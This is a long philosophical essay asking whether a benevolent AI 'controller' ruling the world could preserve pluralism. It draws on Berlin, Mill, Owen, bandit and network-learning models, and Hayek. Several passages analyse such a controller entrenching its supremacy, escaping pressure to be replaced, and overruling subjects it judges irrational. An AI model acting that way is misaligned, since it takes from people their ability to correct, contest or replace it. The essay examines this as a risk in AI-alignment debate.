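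The feeling of loss is weak evidence that values cannot be ranked. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate, though she had no trouble ranking them. People's long failure to find a formula for ranking values is better evidence, but a controller might reason much better than people do. If it announced that it had found a formula, its subjects would have great difficulty telling whether it was right or had made the dangerous mistake that Berlin described.

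### Building several values into an AI

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied on people's preferences instead. In one common method, a person sees two answers from an AI model and must pick the better one. Developers train a scoring function on many such choices, then use it to adjust the model.

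*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that training a machine on forced choices can misrepresent the person choosing. If she has to pick between two answers that are incommensurable to her, she may pick differently on another day, and the machine will classify her as less than fully rational. In earlier work that the paper builds on, a machine has less incentive to defer to a person when it is too certain of what she wants and considers her irrational. A controller trained on such choices might mistake its subjects' conflicting values for confusion and overrule them, as the ruler in *Two Concepts of Liberty* does.

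*Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to build AI systems that accommodate different and conflicting values instead of one universal set. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recommends using several measures of fairness even when they are inconsistent. Engineers can also calculate the *Pareto frontier* without weighting the goods. The frontier is the set of options for which no alternative does better on one good without doing worse on another. Wang describes a study that compared hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sending livers farther gives the sickest patients fairer access but increases transport time and risk. The researchers identified the rules on the frontier and left the final choice to policymakers.

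Austin Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that this only postpones the difficulty, because a system that acts has to pick one policy from the frontier. If it picks by weighting the goods, it has reintroduced a common scale. If it picks arbitrarily, its choice can no longer be said to follow human values. Asking people about every decision would be too slow.

Spizzirri is right that acting requires a choice, but people can sometimes choose without measuring their options on a common scale. Someone who tosses a coin between a career in law and one in music has not measured the value of one against the other, and on Raz's view she has good reasons for whichever career she gets. The objection to arbitrary choice is more serious when the stakes are high. As Wang notes, a coin toss seems fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona but inappropriate for Sartre's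 student. It would be an even stranger way to choose how millions of people live.

Wang also points out that a choice between options on the frontier can be easy. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on it, because the first option doesn't include the cake. Wang's alternative, so far untested, is an AI with several scoring functions that differ slightly in their weights. The AI has a preference only when all the functions agree, and otherwise treats the choice as hard. The choice can stay hard even if one option improves slightly.

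This applies the set of functions from the small-improvement argument, and it shows that an AI need not force all values onto one scale. But whoever chooses the weights has a lot of power. In the example of the two regions, Open would have beaten Rooted outright if the controller had considered only weights for liberty between 55% and 60%. The functions also don't determine what to do when they rank the options differently. Wang thinks that people often resolve hard choices by deliberating until they form a new preference, and that AI agents lack the autonomy to revise their own objectives in this way.

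Some conflicts might disappear on closer study. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that refines its values has some chance of finding an option that is better in every respect. A controller might discover a way of life with as much liberty as Open and as much belonging as Rooted. Berlin claimed, however, that for some conflicts no such option exists.

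Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that having many values is essential to intelligence and not an imperfection that a superintelligence would eliminate. No agent can work through every possible sequence of events. Even a game of chess with 60 turns and 30 possible moves at each has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. Organisms manage because many partly inconsistent values, such as hunger and fear, direct their attention and limit one another.

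This is some reason to doubt that a controller would pursue one crude goal. But a chess player also follows many rules of thumb, such as protecting the king and controlling the centre, while caring only about winning. A controller could likewise use many working values to serve one ultimate value. Even if it had many ultimate values, it would still be a single mind whose decisions bind everyone.

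Other writers want variety in the institutions that govern AI as well as in the AI itself. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes "many legitimate centers of oversight" and argues that people and communities should decide for themselves which goals an AI helps them pursue. Otherwise, it warns, an AI designed to help people flourish could become paternalistic. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (Travis LaCroix, 2026) argues that the question is always whether an AI is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides, and that the people affected need ways to contest the answer. A controller with a hundred scoring functions would meet neither demand if the people it governed had no say in how those functions were weighted.

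## Why did Mill want experiments in living?

Berlin's case for variety depends on some conflicts having no best answer. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–73) gave reasons for wanting variety even if every question has a best answer. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". He called such trials "experiments of living", though later writers usually say "experiments in living".

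Mill worried about pressure from neighbours at least as much as pressure from governments. He thought fear of disapproval had stopped people from even asking themselves what they would like to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* notes that he had felt this pressure himself, as he lost many friends over his long attachment to Harriet Taylor, a married woman who later became his wife.

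### What is wrong with following custom

Mill combined several arguments, which can be distinguished in his account of why an adult should not simply follow custom. He wrote that custom deserves some deference because it is evidence of what other people have learned. But those people may have had too little experience or drawn the wrong lesson from it. Their lesson may also be right for them but wrong for someone with a different character. And even if a custom is good and suits a person, she develops no judgement by following it merely because it is the custom.

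Mill's case for experiments in living rests partly on human fallibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in his chapter on free speech, Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, false or partly true, and that people lose something by suppressing it in each case. Even a false opinion makes others remember why they disagree. He applied the same reasoning to conduct. He admitted that few experiments would improve on established practice, but thought people had to be free to try unusual things to find out which were good. With liberty, he wrote, there are "as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals".

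Mill's argument from difference is that people need different lives even when nobody is mistaken. He wrote that a man cannot get boots that fit unless someone makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that it is no easier to fit him with a life.

Mill's argument from development is that judgement, like a muscle, grows only with use, so people need to make their own choices to develop it. Someone who plans her own life has to observe, reason, decide and then stick to her decision, while someone who lets other people plan it for her only has to imitate.

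Mill's historical evidence mostly supports the argument from fallibility. He thought Europe owed its progress to the differences between its nations and classes. Each wanted to force the others onto its own path, but none succeeded for long, and in time each learned from the rest. He cited China as a warning. It had excellent early customs and an efficient way of impressing them on everybody, and he claimed it had then stood still for thousands of years.

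Mill was wrong about China, where people invented printing, gunpowder and the compass during those years, and economic historians have since tested his claim about Europe much more carefully. His description of Europe is still useful because it attributes the continent's diversity to the fact that no group could impose its way of life on the others, rather than to tolerance. A controller would be the first power able to impose one way of life on everyone.

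### The good path and the automatons

Mill accepted that someone who used no judgement of his own might still be guided "in some good path" and kept out of harm's way. "But what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" he asked. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thought that replacing people with these automatons would be a considerable loss, even though the people of his day were "but starved specimens" of what human beings could become.

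A benevolent controller would not replace people, so the automaton example has little direct bearing on it. But the example shows that Mill cared about more than results, since the automatons would also get the corn grown. He came closer to the case of a controller in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" managing all the affairs of "a mentally passive people". He set aside the difficulty of finding such a ruler and asked what sort of human beings could develop under one.

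A ruler with the power to decide everything may still leave people to choose their own work, friends and religion, so Mill exaggerated when he said that absolute power by its very nature implies passive subjects. A minimal controller would leave people most of the decisions that exercise their judgement. They would lose the final say over war and peace, and Mill thought taking part in politics was one of the best educations a person could have. But most people today have only one vote among millions on such matters, so for them this loss would be small.

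### When people become "much more capable"

Mill wrote that diversity is good "until mankind are much more capable than at present" of seeing every side of the truth. His argument may therefore not apply under a controller that could already see every side.

The argument from fallibility becomes much weaker if the controller knows which customs are mistaken, because most failed experiments are then a waste, and some of them use up people's whole lives. The argument keeps some force because Mill's condition is about mankind. People who remained as fallible as before would need a way to check whether the controller was right, and independent experiments would provide one. Mill also held that all genuine knowledge comes from observation and experience. If so, even a brilliant controller could not work out by pure thought what it would be like to live in a new kind of family, and somebody would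 have to try it. The controller might need far fewer trials than people do now, though whether one coordinated group finds more than many separate ones is a question for formal models.

The argument from difference depends on how well the controller knows each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mill as saying that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Mill also thought that society can only apply general rules, which may not fit the individual. A controller that had observed everyone since childhood would not need general rules, because it could tailor each life to the person living it. The resulting world might be more diverse than ours and still have no pluralism.

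This would require constant surveillance, and Mill already complained that his contemporaries lived under the eye of a "hostile and dreaded censorship". A benevolent controller would be a less frightening observer, but it would miss nothing. Measuring people's tastes would also be a problem, because those tastes depend partly on what people have tried. A controller that chose their experiences would be fitting their lives to tastes it had helped to shape.

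The argument from development still holds however much the controller knows, because people don't exercise their own judgement when it decides for them, just as a teacher doesn't help a pupil by filling in the answers. But a benevolent controller could accept this and deliberately leave people to make their own decisions, including bad ones. So the argument counts against a controller that manages people's lives, but has little force against one that mostly leaves them alone.

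How much the loss of developed judgement matters depends partly on why it is valuable. Some scholars think Mill valued it only because it makes people happier. If so, a controller could refute him by making the people it guided happier still, including in what he called the higher pleasures. Others think he valued a developed character for its own sake, in which case contentment could not fully make up for losing it.

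### Mill's breakdown as a test

An experiment needs a hypothesis and some way of telling whether it has failed. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson finds both in Mill's own life. The hypothesis was Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that pleasure is the only good and that equal amounts of it are equally valuable. Mill's father, a friend of Bentham's, brought him up on it. In *Crisis in My Mental History*, a chapter of his *Autobiography*, Mill recalled that after first reading Bentham at fifteen, he wanted to reform the world and identified his own happiness entirely with that goal.

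At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for. Poetry, especially Wordsworth's, helped him recover.

Anderson thinks the crisis counted against Bentham's theory because the theory could neither explain it nor suggest a remedy. Mill came to believe that some goods, such as beauty and dignity, are higher than others and that people need cultivated feelings to appreciate them. This belief made sense of both his breakdown and his recovery. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) quotes Anderson as saying that a conception of the good must "provide a perspective of self-understanding which is both personally compelling" and able to explain and resolve the person's predicament.

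One breakdown is weak evidence against a theory of the good. Exhaustion could explain it about as well, since Mill had worked under his father's daily supervision since he was a small child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that similar episodes returned throughout his life, so his new beliefs were at best a partial cure. Samuel Clark's *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life* (2010) uses the same *Autobiography* to support a perfectionist reading of Mill, in which a good life is one that develops human capacities. So people can disagree about what an experiment in living showed even when they agree about what happened.

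If Anderson is right, nobody else could have reached the verdict for Mill. A controller might have diagnosed him correctly within a day, but the diagnosis would have passed her test only once Mill himself found it convincing.

### Robert Owen's villages

Schliesser points out that people had run such experiments on whole communities well before *On Liberty*. Robert Owen, a rich manufacturer who later became a famous socialist, ran the Scottish mill village of New Lanark and described it as an experiment in *A New View of Society* (1813–16). He believed that better housed and educated workers would produce far more. He had children start work later so that they had time to learn, provided public lectures for adults, and made a lot of money.

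Owen was, in effect, the benevolent controller of one village. He called his father-in-law's earlier efforts there "very partial", which Schliesser takes to mean that his father-in-law had not fully controlled the villagers' surroundings. Owen thought surroundings formed character, so he wanted full control of them. He declared his principles "applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances" and proposed to apply them to the whole country from the top down. Schliesser suggests reading *On Liberty* partly as an attack on this way of thinking.

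It is hard to know what Owen proved at New Lanark. He picked the measures of success, such as productivity and good order. He taught the village children his principles from an early age, so their approval as adults would have been poor evidence. He also never published his methods or data, so later reformers have little to check.

But observers could compare New Lanark with other mill towns in Britain, and unhappy workers could move to one. A controller of the whole world could imitate this by governing its regions differently, though it would still decide what to measure, and nobody could leave its territory. Owen later turned to small communities organised from below, most famously New Harmony in Indiana, which broke up within a few years. If he had imposed its rules on a whole country, the failure would have harmed far more people.

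### Who decides whether an experiment worked?

To compare two pleasures, Mill deferred to people who had experienced and appreciated both. This test is hard to apply to whole ways of life. Nobody grows up both in a monastery and in a large family, and someone who leaves a strict religion may resent it too much to judge it fairly. A controller that had never lived a human life would not qualify as a judge by Mill's standard. It would have to rely on people's reports, though it could compare millions of them.

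In her later *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) asks how anyone can tell that new norms are better without assuming their own values. She answers that people have reason to trust a change that resulted from learning, either by reducing their biases or through experiments in living.

Her main example is what followed the abolition of slavery, when Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out what free labour would mean in practice. Many white abolitionists already had moral arguments about this, but the freed people contested the terms. Anderson (2014) found in *The Quest for Free Labor* that in every case the freed people's participation led to more freedom than those arguments alone would have established. She concludes that societies are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected helps to design the experiment and interpret its results.

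The abolitionists are a good historical parallel to a benevolent controller, since they sincerely wanted to help people less powerful than themselves and still misjudged what freedom required. But racial prejudice explains part of their mistake, and a controller might not share that prejudice. These experiments also began only after slavery had ended, which in the United States took a war and the power of the central government.

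Ryan Muldoon (2015) argues in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living* that the justification of a political order depends partly on people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives. A controller could not gain this kind of justification merely by governing well. If it allowed many experiments under its rule but prevented people from trying to live without it, they could never test the most important alternative.

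A controller would keep excellent records, so later generations might learn more from its experiments than anyone has from Owen's. But Mill worried that even after people learn that a practice is good, they forget the reasons for it and carry on mechanically if nobody challenges it.

### Whom Mill left out

Mill set a limit on experiments in living. In *Introductory*, the opening chapter of *On Liberty*, he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Society may interfere with a drunkard who fails to support his family, but not with one who only sets a bad example. Mill could therefore have accepted a controller's ban on war, theft and assault. The same chapter defends adults' freedom to join together for any harmless purpose, which would protect communities as well as eccentrics.

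Mill excluded children and societies he called "backward" from this liberty. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He was hardly a neutral judge, since he had worked for almost thirty-five years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

A sufficiently intelligent controller might put all of humanity in the same category. Yvonne Chiu and Robert Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), show why Mill's argument would not support this. Mill thought despotism had to bring about its own end, and that it lost its justification once people could improve through persuasion and free discussion. Whether despotism is justified therefore depends on what its subjects can do, however far the ruler surpasses them. Mill disapproved of Mormon polygamy, for instance, but thought Mormons were open to persuasion,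 so he told their critics to send missionaries instead of using force.

The weakness is that the despot decides when the subjects are ready. Chiu and Taylor think Mill never properly explained why a ruler would work towards being replaced. An AI controller that could defeat every threat to its supremacy would face even less pressure than a colonial government to work towards its own replacement.

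### People who do not want to experiment

Mill thought the greatest difficulty for his view was that most people do not care about individuality. He replied that they benefit from the few who do, because somebody had to start each good custom. He also thought that unoriginal people cannot see the use of originality until somebody shows them.

This reply is much weaker if a controller can supply better schools, medicines and manners without help from eccentrics. Mill would then have to persuade contented people that they were missing something. He thought their contentment itself came from pressure, because people who never follow their own nature end up with "no nature to follow". That may be true of some of them, but it is too convenient as a general answer because it counts every satisfied traditionalist as further evidence of the damage.

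Mill's more modest claim is easier to defend. He approved of "an intelligent following of custom", so a villager who knows about other ways of life and keeps her grandmother's is still making a choice. To make it, she needs other ways of life to exist where she can see them. Mill warned that people who go without diversity for a while quickly become unable to imagine it. If a controller made the world uniform and then asked people whether they missed anything, they might honestly say no.

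## Do separate groups discover more than one coordinated group?

Mill wanted people to try different ways of living because any one way might be wrong. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have since used models and laboratory experiments to show when separate trials help and when they waste effort.

Many of the models are versions of the *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines and does not know which pays best. With each coin, she can either explore by trying an unfamiliar machine or exploit what she knows by playing the best one she has found so far.

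Suppose a clinic treats ten patients a year and must give them all the same drug. The old drug cures 50% of patients. The new drug cures either 60% or 30%, and the doctors think these equally likely. Its expected cure rate is therefore 45%, so a doctor who cares only about this year's patients uses the old drug. Her successors know no more than she did, so they do the same, and nobody ever learns whether the new drug is better. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) describes this problem in general terms, noting that an option may stay untried forever if it looks worse on little evidence. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), such failures are very typical in theory and common in practice, because individuals are reluctant to explore for other people's sake.

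### Five groups instead of one

Now suppose that groups do experiment, but each has a 0.3 probability of settling on the worse of two options through bad luck. The probability that five independent groups all do so is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.002. Otherwise, at least one group has the better option, and the rest can copy it.

This assumes that the groups' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that something misleads all five at once, such as a faulty textbook, and that otherwise each fails independently with probability 0.125. Each group still fails 30% of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But all five now fail together slightly more than 20% of the time, about eighty times as often as before. Five sovereign states might likewise make the same mistakes if they all took advice from the same AI model.

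The calculation also assumes that the groups compare their results honestly afterwards. If they never do, an average of 1.5 groups out of five stay with the worse option, and people are no better off on average than they would be with only one group.

A controller could get the same odds by dividing its territory into five regions that experiment separately. So the arithmetic is a reason to run separate trials, but not to have separate rulers unless a single ruler would make the regions' mistakes more alike or end the trials too early.

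### How groups settle too soon

James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) models an organisation with a central code, meaning its official beliefs. The code is updated towards the beliefs of members whose views are more accurate than the code, while the members gradually adopt the code. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops. March found that the organisation knew more in the end when its members adopted the code slowly, because their unusual beliefs survived long enough for the true ones to enter the code. The organisation did best when the code also changed quickly to match the better-informed members.

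This is encouraging for a controller, because March's organisation also has a centre. A controller could learn quickly from its subjects and teach them slowly. But people who rightly thought it wiser than themselves might adopt its opinions at once, however gently it offered them.

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated agents working without a central coordinator. Their problem had many *local optima*, solutions that no small change improves even though a very different solution would be better. Each agent copied its best-performing neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change. When all the agents could see one another, they soon copied the same early success and got stuck. When each saw only a few others, good solutions spread more slowly, but the agents found better ones in the long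 run.

Kevin Zollman found a similar effect among simulated scientists, in a 2007 paper and in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In the simpler version, treatment A succeeds 50% of the time and treatment B succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the scientists know only that B is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses the treatment she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs based on her own results and her neighbours'. If everyone sees all the results, one run of bad luck can turn them all against B, and then nobody tries B and produces the evidence that would correct them. If they are arranged in a ring and each sees only her own results and those of two neighbours, some are likely to keep testing B.

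Zollman called the useful disagreement *transient* because it must eventually end for everyone to benefit from the better treatment. He thought either limited communication or strong initial opinions could prolong it. But he warned, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that both together would make the disagreement too stable and leave the scientists worse off than either would alone.

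The effect is also fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with different settings, at least 10,000 times each. With ten scientists who each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With a hundred scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment, and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

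Isolation therefore helps only when the evidence is poor compared with the difficulty of the question. In Zollman's example, this is also when a mistake matters least, since choosing A means only one fewer success per thousand trials. But isolation also helps more when data are scarce, as they are for whole societies. There are few societies, and a new kind of family may take a generation to produce one result, so even a large difference between two ways of life could be hard to detect.

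Rosenstock and colleagues thought there were better remedies than withholding data. Researchers can share everything as long as some are stubborn or curious enough to keep testing the less promising theory. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2024) argues more generally that many apparently different ways of improving a group's solutions work by prolonging temporary variety, including inertia, noisy communication and sparse networks.

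### Diverse teams and able teams

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem often cited in favour of diversity. They assumed that no single person always finds the best solution, but that whenever a solution falls short of the best, somebody in the population can improve on it. In a large enough team chosen at random, whenever one member gets stuck, another can then make progress. They compared this team with one chosen purely for ability, from a pool so large that it contains many copies of the single best problem solver. The able team consists of those copies, who all get stuck in the same places.

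In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson identified errors in the theorem's statement and proof, and argued that once they are fixed, the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions. She seems to be right. The random team wins because, by assumption, someone on it can always make progress, while the members of the opposing team are in effect copies of one person. Real experts differ from one another, so the theorem is of little help in deciding whether a real team should prefer variety to skill.

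Hong and Page's theorem would not favour independent groups even if its assumptions were realistic. Its problem solvers work together on one problem and share every improvement, so a controller could employ such a team. If the controller could always find the best solution by itself, the theorem's assumptions would not hold.

### Experiments with people

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), 144 students in Montpellier played a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virus by combining ingredients three at a time. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two paths. To progress beyond the third level, players had to combine the third ingredient from each path.

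In twelve groups, all six players saw one another's results after every attempt. In the other twelve, the players worked in three isolated pairs for the first 36 attempts, then individual players visited other pairs for a few attempts at a time.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Third ingredient on path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
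| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The fully connected groups did better at first. But their members copied whoever was ahead, so they all pursued the same line of remedies, and on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 attempts. All seven partly connected groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) found the opposite in *Collaborative learning in networks*. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for the highest-scoring spots, sharing information through one of eight networks. Groups did better when their networks spread information faster, and their members also explored more.

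A difference between the two tasks could explain this. As Derex and Boyd point out, Mason and Watts's players could jump to any spot on the map at any time, so one lucky guess could rescue a group that was stuck. In the remedy game, a player who had advanced along path A had to go back to much worse remedies to start on path B. The game was also designed to reward combining the paths, so it shows that partial isolation can help, but not how often it does. Still, the remedy game is the better model for many technologies and institutions, because they often build on earlier ones.

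Another explanation is how people copy. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated 100 agents on ten networks. When agents copied the most successful of three contacts, slow networks did better on complex problems. When they copied the most common solution among the three, fast networks did better, because waiting for a solution to become popular already slowed copying. Mason and Watts's players seem to have favoured popular solutions.

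People can also help one another without copying. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulates agents with different skills who could either adopt a neighbour's solution or ask what the neighbour would try next in their place. Sparse networks did better when agents only copied, and dense networks did better when they only collaborated. On complex problems, when fully connected agents only copied, their best solution was worse than the best the same agents found working alone, although copying raised the average. The difference between the best and the average matters for societies, because one country's excellent institution does little for people elsewhere until their own country adopts it.

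Evidence beyond the remedy game also supports slower sharing. In the 16 data-science competitions that Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran for *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), the groups with less efficient networks won every trial. But these findings don't favour isolating cultures from one another. Derex and Boyd's pairs had to meet before they could combine their discoveries, and in the model in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025), the average payoff was highest when agents had an intermediate number of connections.

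### Could a controller assign the experiments itself?

Derex and Boyd decided which players could see one another and when they would meet. A controller could do the same for societies, and might do it better than chance. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed to find both ingredients, all three pairs happened to take the same path, and a controller could have sent one pair down the other path.

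A coordinator could also prevent free-riding. If several clinics can see one another's results, each would prefer the others to test the new drug. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) surveys models of this problem. In one model, any success proves that a risky option is good, and the players become more pessimistic the longer they go without one. In the symmetric equilibrium, the players experiment no more in total than one player would alone, however many there are. A planner would continue for longer because a success would benefit everyone. In other models, players experiment partly to encourage the others to start, and in some settings they can do as well as they would under a planner.

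If a controller knew everything the separate groups knew, it could assign each group the experiment that group would have chosen anyway, so it need never do worse than they would. Separate groups would therefore discover more only if the controller lacked something they had, or if it did not stick to such a plan.

A single coordinated group would have no guarantee of finding the better option. The economist Michael Rothschild's *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) showed this for a firm that does not know how demand depends on its price. The American Economic Association's *Michael Rothschild, Distinguished Fellow 2005* explains that the firm may experiment optimally but still end up charging the wrong price and never learn from its mistake.

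The clinic shows how this can happen. Suppose a planner values each year's cures at 90% of the previous year's. If the new drug is better, it cures one more patient every year, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 cures. If it is worse, a year's trial loses two cures. Even if one year were certain to settle the question, the trial would be worth 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) cures, where *p* is the probability that the new drug is better. That is positive only when *p* is above 1/6.

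The planner starts with *p* at 1/2 and tries the new drug. If three or fewer of the ten patients recover, *p* falls to 0.14 or less, and the planner returns to the old drug permanently, because using the old drug provides no further evidence about the new one. A drug that cures 60% of patients produces a result this bad about 5.5% of the time.

The planner reasoned correctly and still settled on the worse drug. According to Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, this can always happen when the options are independent and the chooser discounts future rewards. If five clinics ran the same trial without seeing one another's results, all five would give up on a better drug after one year only about once in two million times. But if the drug were worse, all five would have lost patients to it. Separate groups may identify the better drug more often than Rothschild's planner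 does, but only by running trials that the planner judged not worth the risk to patients.

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) points out that the result depends on discounting. The paper studies a seller choosing between two theories of demand, and finds simple rules that keep the expected total loss from ignorance below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. The rules work by avoiding prices that would teach the seller nothing. A controller that expected to rule for thousands of years and cared equally about every generation would have a strong reason to keep testing in this way.

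To keep the benefits of separate groups, a benevolent controller would have to keep some people under institutions it believed were worse for them, so that others could learn from the results. It might find that hard to do. Independent societies maintain different institutions without anyone ordering it, because their members think their own way of life is better or are attached to it. These members have the stubbornness that Rosenstock and colleagues recommended for scientists. A controller could ask for volunteers, but it would have to be willing to let them continue when it was nearly sure they were wrong.

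In all these models, somebody has also listed the options and defined success before the agents begin. A central planner works best when the options are known, everyone agrees on what counts as success, the results are easy to observe and the main obstacle is that nobody wants to pay for the trial. Choosing between two known vaccines fits this description, but choosing how to bring up children doesn't, because people disagree about what a good upbringing is and nobody has a complete list of the possibilities. If a controller used a bad measure of success, it would misjudge every region in the same way, as the faulty textbook misled all five groups.

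### Could it simulate them instead?

A sufficiently advanced controller might run its experiments on simulated societies. It could try thousands of constitutions without making anyone live under the bad ones. It could also run each simulation many times to separate the effects of the rules from luck.

Anyone could simulate Derex and Boyd's game, because they wrote down all 16 new ingredients and a formula for every score. A simulation of a society would have to include things nobody has written down, such as unexpected uses for new laws, ways of evading them, and new customs and technologies that open up further choices. It would need to get the general range of possibilities right, including ones no real society has reached, though it would not need to predict which inventions appear. It would also have to show how it feels to live under the new rules, which Mill thought people could learn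 only by trying it.

Repeating a simulation reduces chance errors but not errors in its assumptions. If it assumes people resent being managed less than they do, every run will repeat that mistake. A controller could build several simulators on different assumptions, which would help to the extent that their mistakes differed.

A controller could find mistakes in its simulations by comparing them with real societies, and more varied societies would provide a better test. Past records might be enough to check a simulated change in a tax rate, but not a simulation of a kind of family that nobody has ever lived in. Some people would have to try living that way before the controller knew how far to trust its simulation. If the controller had already made the world uniform, it would have the least evidence about other ways of living, which are the ones it would need to simulate.

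More accurate simulations might also make the simulated people conscious, in which case failed experiments would harm them instead of real people. The controller could avoid this by simulating people in less detail, but it would then have less reason to trust what it learned about how real people would live.

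## Do rival governments find better policies than a single one?

Unlike the agents in bandit models, governments have voters to please and reasons to hide their failures, so a promising policy may never be tried and a bad one may spread. Political theorists and economists have still found several reasons to expect many governments to do better than one.

### Trying, moving and competing

In 1932, the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to enter the ice business. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a single brave state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The other states keep their own laws while they watch the results, and adopt the new law if it works.

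Callander and Harstad (2013) object in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* that an experiment that poses no risk to other states may not benefit them either, if their needs or preferences are too different for them to copy it. They also point out that independent countries can learn from one another just as states in a federation can.

The economist Charles Tiebout described a different mechanism in 1956. Suppose one town has high taxes and excellent schools, and the next has low taxes and poor schools. Parents move to the first and childless people to the second, so both get closer to what they want without any official asking them. A town that provides poor services for the taxes it charges loses residents, which gives it a reason to improve. This works only if people can afford to move and have enough towns to choose from. It does not require independent governments, so a controller could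 preserve it by letting regions set their own taxes and run their own schools, although nobody could move beyond the controller's reach.

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, argued in a 1945 essay that the main problem for any central planner is knowledge, because the facts an economy depends on never exist in one place. One person knows which ships are sailing half empty, and another knows which machine is idle. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it, though few know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. A planner would have to gather all this knowledge first, and much of it is out of date within days or hard to put into words.

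Hayek later called competition a "discovery procedure". Nobody knows in advance which product or method will win, and competition would be pointless if anyone did.

His argument fits firms better than governments. A firm that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt, but a government can misjudge its citizens and still last for decades, with no prices to reveal the mistake. His argument is also against planning rather than against having a single ruler. A minimal controller could leave markets free to set prices.

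### Could an AI know enough?

An AI controller might have much less difficulty collecting dispersed knowledge than planners in Hayek's day, who had telephones and filing cabinets. It might read every invoice and sensor in the world minute by minute, and it could ask billions of people questions in their own languages. But it would still lack facts that do not exist yet, such as how people will respond to a law that nobody has ever passed.

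AI researchers often describe a task by the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a particular new situation, and they assume these probabilities stay the same whatever policy the AI follows. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails once an AI acts among people, companies and other AIs, because they notice its policy and change their behaviour. The harder the AI exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to act differently, and the sooner the pattern disappears.

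Suppose a controller notices that villages with many clinics are healthy, and starts paying villages for each clinic they open. Some villages open clinics without doctors, so the number of clinics becomes a weak indicator of health. The controller's data were accurate, but they came from villages that weren't being paid to open clinics.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why even a very intelligent controller might fail to predict these responses: there are no data on a situation that has never occurred, there are too many possible combinations of responses to work through, and people who know they are being predicted may react to the prediction itself.

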